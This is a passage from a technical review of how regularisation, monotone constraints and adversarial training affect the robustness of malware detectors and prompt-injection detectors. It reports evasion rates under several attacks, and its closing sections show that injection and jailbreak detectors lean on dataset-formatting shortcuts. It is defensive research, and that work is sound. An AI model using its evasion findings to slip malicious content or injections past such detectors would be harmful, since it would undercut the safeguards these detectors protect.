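$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\lVert w\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert^*$ on the changes is the dual of the norm on the weights, so a limit on the sum of the changes corresponds to a penalty on the largest weight, as before.

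The proof relies on the fact that every choice of weights misclassifies at least one training example. The loss on that example rises linearly as its margin falls, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on it adds exactly $c\lVert w\rVert$. Splitting the budget among several examples cannot add more.

A budget shared across the whole training set gives weak protection against evasion. With DREBIN's 129,013 applications, 20 changes to one application would use up a budget of 20 and leave none for the rest. A malware author can make 20 changes to every malicious file, and one author's changes don't use up another's budget. If each of the $m$ training examples had its own budget of $c$, the changes could add up to $mc$, and Xu and colleagues note that the corresponding penalty could be up to $m$ times as strong. They consider that too conservative because it allows for the worst possible change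 to every example at once. Their objection is reasonable if the changes are noise, but much less so if someone is choosing them.

The equivalence uses the norm itself, whereas a standard support vector machine (SVM) uses its square. The squared version gives the same solutions at a different penalty strength, so a developer can't read the attacker's budget directly from the weight decay setting. The standard penalty also treats changes in all directions alike. Xu and colleagues recommend studying how the data vary and choosing the penalty to match. For DREBIN, that would mean using a penalty that distinguishes properties an attacker can easily add from those that are hard to change.

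### Tuned weight decay on three malware datasets

The weight decay that works best on ordinary data can differ enormously between datasets. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, developed a neural network that learns to detect malware month by month from partly labelled data. They searched weight decay values from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-9}$ together with the learning rate and other settings. They also tuned six existing training methods for comparison, with values down to $10^{-7}$. These were the winning values:

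| Method | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) | APIGraph (Android) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| HCL | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| CADE | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| MIR | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| CBRS | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| EWC | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| AGEM | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Every method's selected penalty was weakest or joint weakest on BODMAS, so that dataset probably favours light regularisation. SEED's very strong penalty on AndroZoo seems specific to that method, because the values selected for the other methods there were at least a hundred times smaller. SEED's values for BODMAS and AndroZoo are at opposite ends of the search range, so values outside it might have worked even better.

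SEED's other settings also varied by dataset. The learning rate was $10^{-1}$ on BODMAS and APIGraph but $10^{-2}$ on AndroZoo. Stored older samples made up 50% of each batch on BODMAS, 30% on AndroZoo and 60% on APIGraph, and the share of malware among them also differed. In plain gradient descent, weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That fraction would be $10^{-10}$ on BODMAS and $10^{-3}$ on AndroZoo. Over 10,000 steps without any gradient from the data, the BODMAS weights would shrink by one part in a million, while the AndroZoo weights would shrink almost to zero. Some of these differences may have had little effect, because the winning values don't show how much worse the alternatives performed.

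Amalapuram and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and the theory for linear detectors does little to predict how these settings would affect robustness to such attacks. SEED uses batch normalisation, so halving all the weights that feed into a unit leaves its rescaled output almost unchanged. Small weights therefore need not mean a small response to the input. It is also unclear whether stronger weight decay would help or hurt, since Zimmer and Karame found that weaker decay often made image classifiers more robust to transfer attacks. A developer who copies a weight decay value from one malware dataset to another has no good reason to expect the best clean accuracy or better protection.

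### A secure SVM for Android malware

When the attacker can make only a few changes, the largest weight matters more than the L2 norm. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this to the original DREBIN detector, a linear SVM that uses the same kind of Android properties as the neural networks of Grosse and colleagues. They kept its usual objective but restricted each weight to a fixed range:

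$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

Training takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. The lower limit caps how much the attacker can reduce the score by adding a feature, and the upper limit caps how much they can reduce it by removing one. Developers can set tighter limits for features that are easy to manipulate. The drawback is that the detector relies on many features, some redundant, which makes its decisions harder to summarise.

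Forcing an attacker to make more changes helps because some changes are risky. For example, to remove a suspicious call from the code, the attacker has to hide it with encryption, which may introduce other suspicious calls or break the application.

Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One knew nothing about the detector and used DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises program code. Another imitated the feature frequencies of benign applications, a third attacked a substitute classifier, and the strongest knew the detector's exact weights. They also distinguished attackers who could only add features from those who could also remove them from the code. In their tests, the secure SVM was harder to evade than other classifiers, including earlier ones designed for security, and it was somewhat robust to DexGuard's disguises. It detected slightly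 less malware when there was no attack.

This is limited evidence about unseen attacks, because Demontis and colleagues recommend tuning the weight limits on simulated attacks. They chose the settings that maximised a weighted sum of clean accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack, averaged over numbers of changed features from one to a set maximum, so they selected the defence partly for its performance against that attack. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) also describes the ordinary SVM as easy to fool with very few added features, so the secure version was compared with a weak baseline.

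Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) later ran a much harder test in *More Is Never Less*. They used 224,965 applications uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of which were malware. They trained each detector on the 2021 applications and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled ones, then tested it on applications from the 30 months starting in July 2022.

Their attackers transplanted pieces of benign code into the malware, with up to 100 pieces per application. The random attack used any piece from a collection of 33,280, and the informed random attack used only pieces that add features the detector can see. EvadeDroid queries the detector and keeps randomly chosen pieces that lower the score, while AdvDroidZero uses queries to guide a search. The white-box attack knows the model and picks the most effective piece at each step. Herzog and colleagues used precomputed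 lists of the features each piece adds, and describe 100 pieces as a stress test. The figures are the shares of detected malware that then evaded the detector:

| Attack | Ordinary SVM | Secure SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| Informed random | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| AdvDroidZero | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| EvadeDroid | 100% | 100% |
| White-box | 100% | 100% |

The secure SVM offered almost no protection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Demontis and colleagues designed it for attackers who make only a limited number of changes. The weights in this version ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so an attacker must add at least seven features to hide malware with a score of 3, and one piece of code can add several. The limits made evasion harder, but not enough to stop an attacker who could add up to 100 pieces of code.

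Tighter limits on the weights might have worked better. Herzog and colleagues chose limits that performed close to the best on clean data, rather than tuning them on simulated attacks, which Demontis and colleagues recommend. When the attacked malware was also available for the monthly updates, the white-box attack still evaded the secure SVM between 86% and 90% of the time.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

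Additions help the attacker only if some features have negative weights. If the lower limit on every weight is zero, adding features can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it. A detector with this property is monotone. If $S$ is the set of features in an application and $S'$ is any larger set that contains all of them, then

$$S \subseteq S' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(S) \le f(S')$$

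If the detector catches a piece of malware in its original form, it will therefore still catch it after any number of additions, even if the attacker knows every weight or invents a new way to choose what to add. Levine and Feizi's randomised classifier also gives a guarantee that holds for every attack method, but only up to a fixed number of changes.

Herzog and colleagues tested this idea on the linear detector by training it with the secure SVM's procedure and restricting the weights to between 0 and 2. None of the five attacks evaded the resulting monotone detector, but it was less accurate on unattacked applications. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here on a scale from 0 to 100) was only 23.6, compared with 26.9 for the secure SVM and 30.5 for the ordinary SVM.

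Monotone detectors lose performance because no feature can count as evidence that an application is harmless. Permission to send text messages may be suspicious in a torch application but normal in a messaging one. An ordinary detector can learn that other features of messaging applications offset the permission. A monotone detector must score the messaging application at least as high as an application with only that permission. If a benign application has every feature of a piece of malware, the detector cannot catch the malware without also flagging the benign application.

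Neural networks can lose even more performance. Herzog and colleagues made a version of Grosse and colleagues' network in which no weight in any layer could be negative. It was never evaded, but its F1 fell from 37.5 to 13.1. When they applied the constraint only to the output layer, F1 fell to 17.5 and the white-box attack evaded the network every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

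### MalSets and its guarantee

To reduce this downside, Herzog and colleagues developed MalSets, which builds the guarantee into how the detector combines features. A text encoder turns each feature string into a list of numbers. A single small neural network then converts each list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, or channels, MalSets keeps the highest value across all the application's features. The final score is a constant plus a weighted sum of these maxima, with non-negative weights.

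$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} v_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad v_j \ge 0$$

Here $\phi_j(s)$ is the value that feature $s$ gives channel $j$. Adding a feature cannot lower a channel's maximum, and because the final weights are non-negative, it cannot lower the score either. The weights inside the small network can have any sign, so it can learn more freely than a network whose weights must all be non-negative. The text encoder also lets MalSets use strings that first appear after training, which matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year.

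The experiment includes several detectors trained with dropout, which allows a rough comparison between that kind of regularisation and a hard constraint:

| Detector | Dropout rate in at least part of the network | F1 without an attack | Detected malware that evaded under the white-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDrebin, based on Grosse and colleagues' network | 50% | 37.5 | 100% |
| DRMD | 50% | 43.6 | 100% |
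| MalCertain | 40% | 29.9 | 95.7% |
| MalSets without the final constraint | 30% | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| HCC | 20% | 38.1 | 100% |
| RAMDA | 10% | 36.3 | 64.4% |
| MalSets | 30% | 38.4 | 0% |

These detectors differ in much more than their dropout rates, so the table can't show whether dropout helped any of them. RAMDA, for instance, has the lowest dropout rate and was evaded least among the unconstrained detectors, but its designers built it to withstand adversarial inputs. The two MalSets versions make a better comparison because they use the same dropout rate and differ only in the constraint on the final weights. Without the constraint, the white-box attack succeeded almost every time.

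The constraint lowered F1 by 9.7 points, or about a fifth. In the same relative terms, F1 fell by 23% for the monotone SVM compared with the ordinary SVM, and by 65% for the fully constrained neural network. The larger vocabulary probably helped. Herzog and colleagues found the unavoidable conflict between malware and benign applications for 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, compared with 3% when it could use every string.

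The 0% evasion rate covers only malware that MalSets caught before the attack, so MalSets can still miss other malware. Its F1 of 38.4 shows that detection over these 30 months was difficult even without an attack. The unconstrained version detects malware better when nobody attacks it, but the white-box attack reduced its F1 to 2.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. AdvDroidZero reduced the unconstrained version's F1 only to 36.0, so the practical value of the constraint depends heavily on the attacker.

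Monthly retraining also narrows the difference. When attacked malware was available for labelling and retraining, the unconstrained version had an F1 of 36.7 under the white-box attack, close to that of MalSets. Its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the classifier's uncertainty about the application was too low to prompt an analyst's review.

The guarantee applies only if the detector can still extract every feature it found in the original application, so it doesn't cover attacks that remove or hide malicious features. For example, encrypting a network address in the code can prevent DREBIN from extracting it as a feature, which can lower the score. The decryption code may add new features, but these cannot lower a monotone score. The guarantee also doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious features to benign applications that later enter the training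 data.

MalSets may be particularly sensitive to removal because each channel takes its value from a single feature. If an attacker hides that feature, the channel drops to the next-highest value, no matter how many weaker signs of malware remain. The secure SVM's upper limits reduce the effect of removing any one feature, and a monotone detector could use such limits too. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal attacks, so their results don't show how much these attacks would weaken MalSets.

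## Regularisation during adversarial training

MalSets and the secure SVM restrict a detector's weights. Adversarial training leaves the weights free and changes the inputs from which the detector learns. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\bar{x}\in\mathcal{S}(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\bar{x}),\, y\big)\Big]$$

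Here $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker could produce. The inner problem is to find the version in this set that raises the loss most under the current weights. The outer problem is an ordinary weight update, computed on that version. Each update changes the model, so the search has to start again at the next step.

The attacker in this study can add features to a program but not remove them. Malware with features $(1,0,0)$ therefore has four versions: $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Suppose a linear detector has weights $(2,-1,-0.5)$. The original program scores 2, and the worst version, with both features added, scores 0.5. With a logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, a training step on the original raises the first weight by 0.012 and does not change the other two, because their inputs are 0. A step on the worst version raises all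 three weights by 0.038. Adversarial training thus changes the weights of features absent from the original program, which dropout hardly penalises.

A developer can use dropout or weight decay without deciding what an attacker might do. Adversarial training, however, requires the developer to specify which changes an attacker can make to an input and how to search for the worst one. For a linear detector, a formula gives the worst change exactly, but for a neural network the search finds only an approximation. The trained model may still be vulnerable to changes outside the specified set, and to changes inside it that the search missed.

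### Robust overfitting and dropout

Adversarially trained models can overfit even when the attack stays the same. Their robust accuracy keeps rising on the training samples but falls on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried several regularisers against it on images in 2020. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that only early stopping helped, and only to a degree. Kulynych and colleagues later got a similar benefit from gradient noise.

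Rice and colleagues had not tested dropout, so Yang and colleagues did. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and an attack that takes ten gradient steps and changes each pixel by at most about 8 of its 255 levels. They compared ordinary adversarial training with two variants. Robust self-training minimises a mixture of the losses on clean and attacked images, and TRADES penalises predictions that change under attack. The dropout rate was 50% on SVHN and 20% on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, in percentage points:

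| Data and training method | Robust test accuracy, no dropout | Robust test accuracy, dropout | Gap, no dropout | Gap, dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 54.2% | 57.9% | 25.7 | 6.5 |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 51.4% | 55.2% | 36.0 | 11.3 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 58.1% | 63.2% | 23.9 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 43.5% | 43.1% | 49.9 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 41.8% | 40.2% | 43.5 | 33.1 |
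| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.6% | 52.3% | 42.7 | 26.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy in all six comparisons, but it raised robust test accuracy in only four. With robust self-training on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by ten points because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 85% to 73%. Robust accuracy on the test images fell too. Even for TRADES on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised robust test accuracy, most of the narrowing came from a 12-point drop on the training images. Clean test accuracy rose in all six cases, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models had become less robust.

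Without adversarial training, dropout offered no protection. Robust accuracy on SVHN was 2.7% without dropout and 1.5% with it, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0% either way.

This experiment changes the dropout setting while keeping the training method fixed, so it isolates the effect of dropout better than a comparison between different defences. But the dropout results cover only new images under one familiar kind of attack. They also include just one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the small losses on CIFAR-10 could be chance.

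### When training on a one-step attack fails

The inner search is slow because each step needs another gradient calculation. Developers can save time by training on one-step attacks, but this risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model withstands the one-step attack but loses its protection against multi-step ones.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how misleading accuracy under the training attack can be. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The first column of results below is from the point in training when accuracy under a ten-step attack was highest. The last column is from a separate model trained with a penalty on unusually large weights.

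| Test images | Best point in training | End of training | End of training, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 54.7% | 80.8% | 74.8% |
| One-step attack | 34.3% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Ten-step attack | 26.0% | 0% | 36.2% |
| Fifty-step attack | 17.9% | 0% | 22.7% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks | 12.6% | 0% | 15.7% |

The finished model had no protection left against any of the stronger attacks. A developer who tested only clean images and the training attack would have missed this, because results on both improved greatly.

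Zhao and colleagues compare this collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. The one-step attack uses the correct label to calculate its changes, so those changes can contain information about the label. In this account, the model learns to recognise the class from the attack's pattern. A result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, supports this explanation. One collapsed model classified images more accurately after the one-step attack (47.4%) than before it (39.4%).

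They also added a training term that pushed each image's perturbation away from its class average, and the collapse did not occur. This fits the backdoor account but does not prove it, because the term may have stabilised training in some other way. Two older methods based on different ideas also prevented the collapse in all three of their runs.

The choice of weight penalty made a large difference. Collapsed models contained a few weights far from the average size in their layer. An ordinary squared-weight penalty did not prevent the collapse, and cutting off extreme weights helped only partly. Zhao and colleagues instead used a penalty that grows exponentially. Leaving out a tiny constant, each layer contributes

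$$\sum_w \exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar{w}|}{\bar{w}} - 10\right)|w-\bar{w}|$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average absolute weight in the layer. For a weight of $3\bar{w}$, the exponential factor is about 0.0003, so the penalty hardly matters. For a weight of $13\bar{w}$, the factor is 7.4. The model can therefore use ordinary weights almost freely, whereas a squared penalty shrinks them all.

All three runs without this penalty collapsed, while none of the three with it did. Both sets of runs used the same training attack, so this is good evidence that a regulariser can determine whether protection extends to attack methods absent from training. However, those methods all stayed within the same 16-level limit, and robust accuracy under the strongest was still only 15.7%.

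Dropout may also help with this problem. In *Single-Step Adversarial Training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), Vivek and Babu started with a high dropout rate and reduced it during training. They reported that their image classifiers withstood multi-step attacks about as well as models trained on such attacks.

### Malware detectors and attacks they did not train on

In the first malware experiment, Grosse and colleagues trained their Android detector and then generated adversarial malware against it once, without repeating the inner search during training. They continued training for one epoch with 20, 100 or 250 of these samples. They then ran the same attack against the retrained network, so the experiment did not test it against a new attack method.

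The results were mixed. For a network trained on batches with 30% malware, retraining with 100 adversarial samples reduced the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but using 250 samples increased it to 79%. With 50% malware, the best result was a reduction from 69% to 68%. Elsewhere in the paper, the first network's evasion rate before retraining is 63%, not 73%, so even the six-point improvement is uncertain. Grosse and colleagues conclude that retraining consistently reduces evasion, but these figures don't show a consistent reduction. They also suggest repeating the process, since the samples in a single round are adversarial only to the old weights.

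They had more success with distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities instead of plain labels. In one case this reduced evasion to 38.5%, but it also made the network miss more unmodified malware. Their attack follows the gradient of the output probabilities, and distillation can make that gradient less useful. Without testing a different attack, we can't tell how much of the gain was gradient masking.

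Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran the inner search at every training step and tested each network against several attacks. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs, each represented by the presence or absence of 22,761 system functions. Each training batch contained adversarial malware and unmodified benign programs.

Four of their search methods use the gradient of the loss. Two make small steps through values between 0 and 1, then round the result using either fixed or random thresholds. Another can add several features at each step, and the last changes one feature at a time. The fifth method is Grosse and colleagues' search. The table shows the false-positive rate, followed by the percentage of malware that each network missed:

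| Search used in training | False positives | Missed, no attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several features | One feature | Grosse and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.2 | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 9.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 11.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
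| Several features | 8.2 | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One feature | 9.1 | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse and colleagues' | 4.3 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Under the attack used in its training, each adversarially trained network missed at most 1.6 percentage points more malware than with no attack. Results were very different under new attacks, even though these could also only add features. The network trained on the one-feature search missed 7.9% of malware under that attack and at least 91.8% under each of the other attacks.

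The one-feature search probably produced poor training examples. At each step, its published rule selects the most damaging change to any single feature. If that change would remove a feature the program already has, the rule cancels it, and the search then selects and cancels the same removal at every remaining step. The counts of distinct malware versions seen in training support this explanation. Training with the one-feature search yielded no more versions than ordinary training, while training with random rounding yielded about four times as many. The one-feature search can also add at most 50 features, whereas the rounding attacks can add far more.

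Random rounding gave the best protection overall. Compared with fixed rounding, it cut the share of malware missed under Grosse and colleagues' attack from 99.2% to 35.0%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues credit the wider variety of training examples for this. The network trained with random rounding also had the highest false-positive rate, 11.8%, so part of its advantage might disappear if all the networks had the same rate. But a difference of two or three points is unlikely to explain a 64-point improvement.

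### Changed pixels and changed programs

The Al-Dujaili attacks search in different ways, but they all add features. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compares two attacks that change a program's representation in different ways. The detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. Each month, the researchers train it on a fixed set of older samples and 500 newly labelled ones, then test it on the following month's malware.

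One attack knows the whole model and changes the image's pixels directly. The other, MalGuise, rewrites parts of the program without changing what it does, using only the detector's scores as guidance. Li and colleagues trained detectors on each attack and tested them on both. Attack success is the share of detected malware that then evades the detector. Clean detection is the share of all unmodified test malware that it catches. The figures are averages over five months and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%:

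| Attack used in training | Success of pixel attack, up to 8 levels | Success of MalGuise | Clean detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Pixel changes of up to 2 levels | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8 levels | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new samples only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new samples | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Protection did not carry over from one kind of attack to the other. Training on pixel changes of up to 8 levels lowered MalGuise's average success from 12.9% to 10.2%, but the monthly results varied by much more than that. Clean detection fell by almost 13 points. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against pixel changes.

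For an operator, it matters more that pixel training fails against MalGuise than that MalGuise training fails against the pixel attack. MalGuise produces working malware, whereas the pixel attack changes the detector's input without producing a program that would generate the altered image. A developer who trained on the pixel attack for convenience could therefore weaken ordinary detection without gaining protection against modified programs.

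Protection could fail even against a stronger version of the same attack. Against the detector trained on pixel changes of up to 2 levels, changes within that limit succeeded 3.2% of the time, but changes of up to 8 levels succeeded 75.9% of the time. Raising the limit allows changes that were outside the training search, whereas adding steps to the attack searches the same permitted changes more thoroughly.

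The best defence against MalGuise was applied only to the new month's samples. Extending it to the older samples reduced attack success by another 1.9 points, but cut clean detection by more than half and took about 77 times as long as training the undefended detector. Both versions used adversarial programs generated in advance against the undefended detector, rather than repeating the search during training. These programs still helped when MalGuise ran a new search against the retrained detector, so a single round of generation can sometimes be enough.

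These success rates probably understate the danger. To compare all nine detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every detector had caught, and these samples were the easiest to detect. At the strictest false-positive rate, this left as few as 54 samples in one month. Success also depended heavily on the detector. On the same kind of malware test set, MalGuise evaded MalConv, the raw-byte network, more than 90% of the time.

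### Holding the training attack fixed

Results are more encouraging when the test attack resembles the training attack but uses more search effort. According to *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Lucas and colleagues made raw-byte malware detectors more resistant to high-effort attacks in 2023 by training them on low-effort ones. *RoMA* also trains a raw-byte network, but to assign malware to one of 18 hacking groups. All its inputs are malicious, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms on benign programs.

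RoMA combines a one-step attack with shared perturbations, patterns of changes that it learns during training and reuses across files. It also adds two consistency penalties. One brings clean and attacked files from the same hacking group together in the model's internal representation and separates them from other groups' files. The other penalises differences between the predictions for a file and its attacked version.

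Sun and colleagues removed these parts in turn, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the penalties from that of the training attack. They tested each model with a 50-step attack that had full access to it:

| Training attack | Consistency penalties | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | No | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| One step | Yes | 90.7% | 14.2% |
| One step with shared perturbations | No | 83.6% | 51.1% |
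| One step with shared perturbations | Yes | 91.0% | 80.1% |

The penalties raised robust accuracy by about 4 points with the simple training attack and by 29 points with the stronger one. They also reversed the loss of clean accuracy that the shared perturbations had caused. Most of the benefit came from the grouping penalty. Robust accuracy was 55.7% without it and 79.0% without the prediction penalty. How much a regulariser helps can therefore depend heavily on the attack used in training. A developer who tested these penalties only with the simple attack would have seen little reason to keep them.

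The choice of test attack mattered just as much. Sun and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a successful change. Under that attack, the competing method NuAT had 85.7% robust accuracy, close to RoMA's 88.0%, but it fell to 1.8% under the 50-step attack. This shows that an attack can be new to a model and still be too weak to reveal its flaws. Sun and colleagues did not report results for a gradient-free attack, which would be a useful check on RoMA's unusually high 80.1%.

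No similar comparison seems to exist for dropout, batch size or weight decay in an adversarially trained malware detector, though Wang and colleagues combined adversarial training with random feature nullification. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used batches of 16 for every network. Li and colleagues used 50% dropout and batches of 32 for all nine detectors, having chosen these settings from ten configurations by accuracy on unattacked data. Dropout may be more promising to vary first than batch size. In Yang and colleagues' image experiments, dropout changed the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models by between −1.5 and +8 points, whereas batch size changed it by only about one point in Gowal and colleagues' tests without extra data.

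## New data sources, attack families and time periods

Security classifiers also fail on new inputs that nobody designed to evade them. A common reason is shortcut learning, which Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020: a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with the task. In security data, the shortcut is often the source of the data. If every text in a collection of office emails is harmless and every text in a jailbreak collection is malicious, a classifier can label both correctly by recognising each collection's formatting.

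In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector on short standalone prompts, then tried it on longer documents. The detector flagged almost every harmless document, because it had learned to recognise unfamiliar kinds of text instead of injections.

### How a penalty can favour the shortcut

Suppose a prompt detector has two features. The first is a genuine sign of an attack and equals 1 for malicious prompts and −1 for benign ones. The second records formatting that differs between the malicious and benign sources, and equals 3 or −3. With a label of $y = \pm 1$, every training example is $x = (y, 3y)$, and its margin is

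$$y\,(w \cdot x) = w_1 + 3w_2$$

Many pairs of weights give a margin of 1 on the training data, but they behave very differently on a new source:

| Weights | Squared L2 norm | Margin from formatting | Margin if formatting is absent | Margin if formatting is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0.33) | 0.11 | 100% | 0 | −1 |

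The weights (0.1, 0.3) have the smallest norm of all the pairs that reach this margin, so weight decay favours them. Tuning the penalty doesn't help, because every training example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 3), and a stronger penalty shrinks both weights without changing their ratio. Batch size and learning rate can't change the ratio either, if plain stochastic gradient descent starts from weights of zero.

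The formatting feature is larger because formatting usually leaves traces in many places at once. Nine features of size 1 that all record the same formatting have the same effect on weight decay as one feature of size 3, but not on input dropout. With two features, dropout adds the least variance for a given margin when each feature supplies half the margin. With nine copies of the formatting feature, it adds the least variance when all ten features contribute equally, so formatting again supplies 90% of the margin.

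A training example that contradicts the shortcut can break this pattern. If one malicious prompt has benign formatting, its features are (1, −3), and the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 are (1, 0). Their squared norm is ten times that of the shortcut weights (0.1, 0.3). With a strong penalty, keeping the shortcut and misclassifying the one exception can therefore give a lower training objective. More regularisation may increase the reliance on formatting when exceptions are rare.

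### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin tested whether prompt detectors work on sources they were not trained on. Across the 18 datasets, 47% of the prompts are malicious. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained a detector on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every dataset. Ordinary cross-validation divides the combined prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing.

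Fomin ran both tests on classifiers that read the internal activations of four language models:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave one dataset out | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation hides almost all the differences between the models. With Llama, about one malicious–benign pair in 250 is ranked in the wrong order under cross-validation, compared with one in 11 on a new dataset.

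Part of the gap may come from how AUC was calculated. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pools the scores from all the rounds. AUC is based on comparing pairs of scores, and most of these pairs come from two separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't have this problem, but for the six datasets with official test splits, it was also 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when Fomin excluded the whole dataset from training.

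Results also varied widely between similar datasets, so a detector's result on one new dataset does not reliably predict its result on another. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the Llama detector caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. Detectors also differed on the same dataset. The Llama detector caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the detector based on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

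Llama's activations contain plenty of information about which dataset a text came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any one text. Guessing at random among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

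To find shortcuts, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight changed when one dataset was missing from training. For feature $j$, with weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ without dataset $i$, the retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.2. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5 and so count as shortcuts. The exact share is not very informative because it depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

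Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information, much like the nine formatting features in the example, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin then tried seven ways to make the detectors work better on new datasets. The changes are in accuracy when the tested dataset is absent from training:

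| Fix | Change in points |
| --- | --- |
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | −0.1 to 0 |
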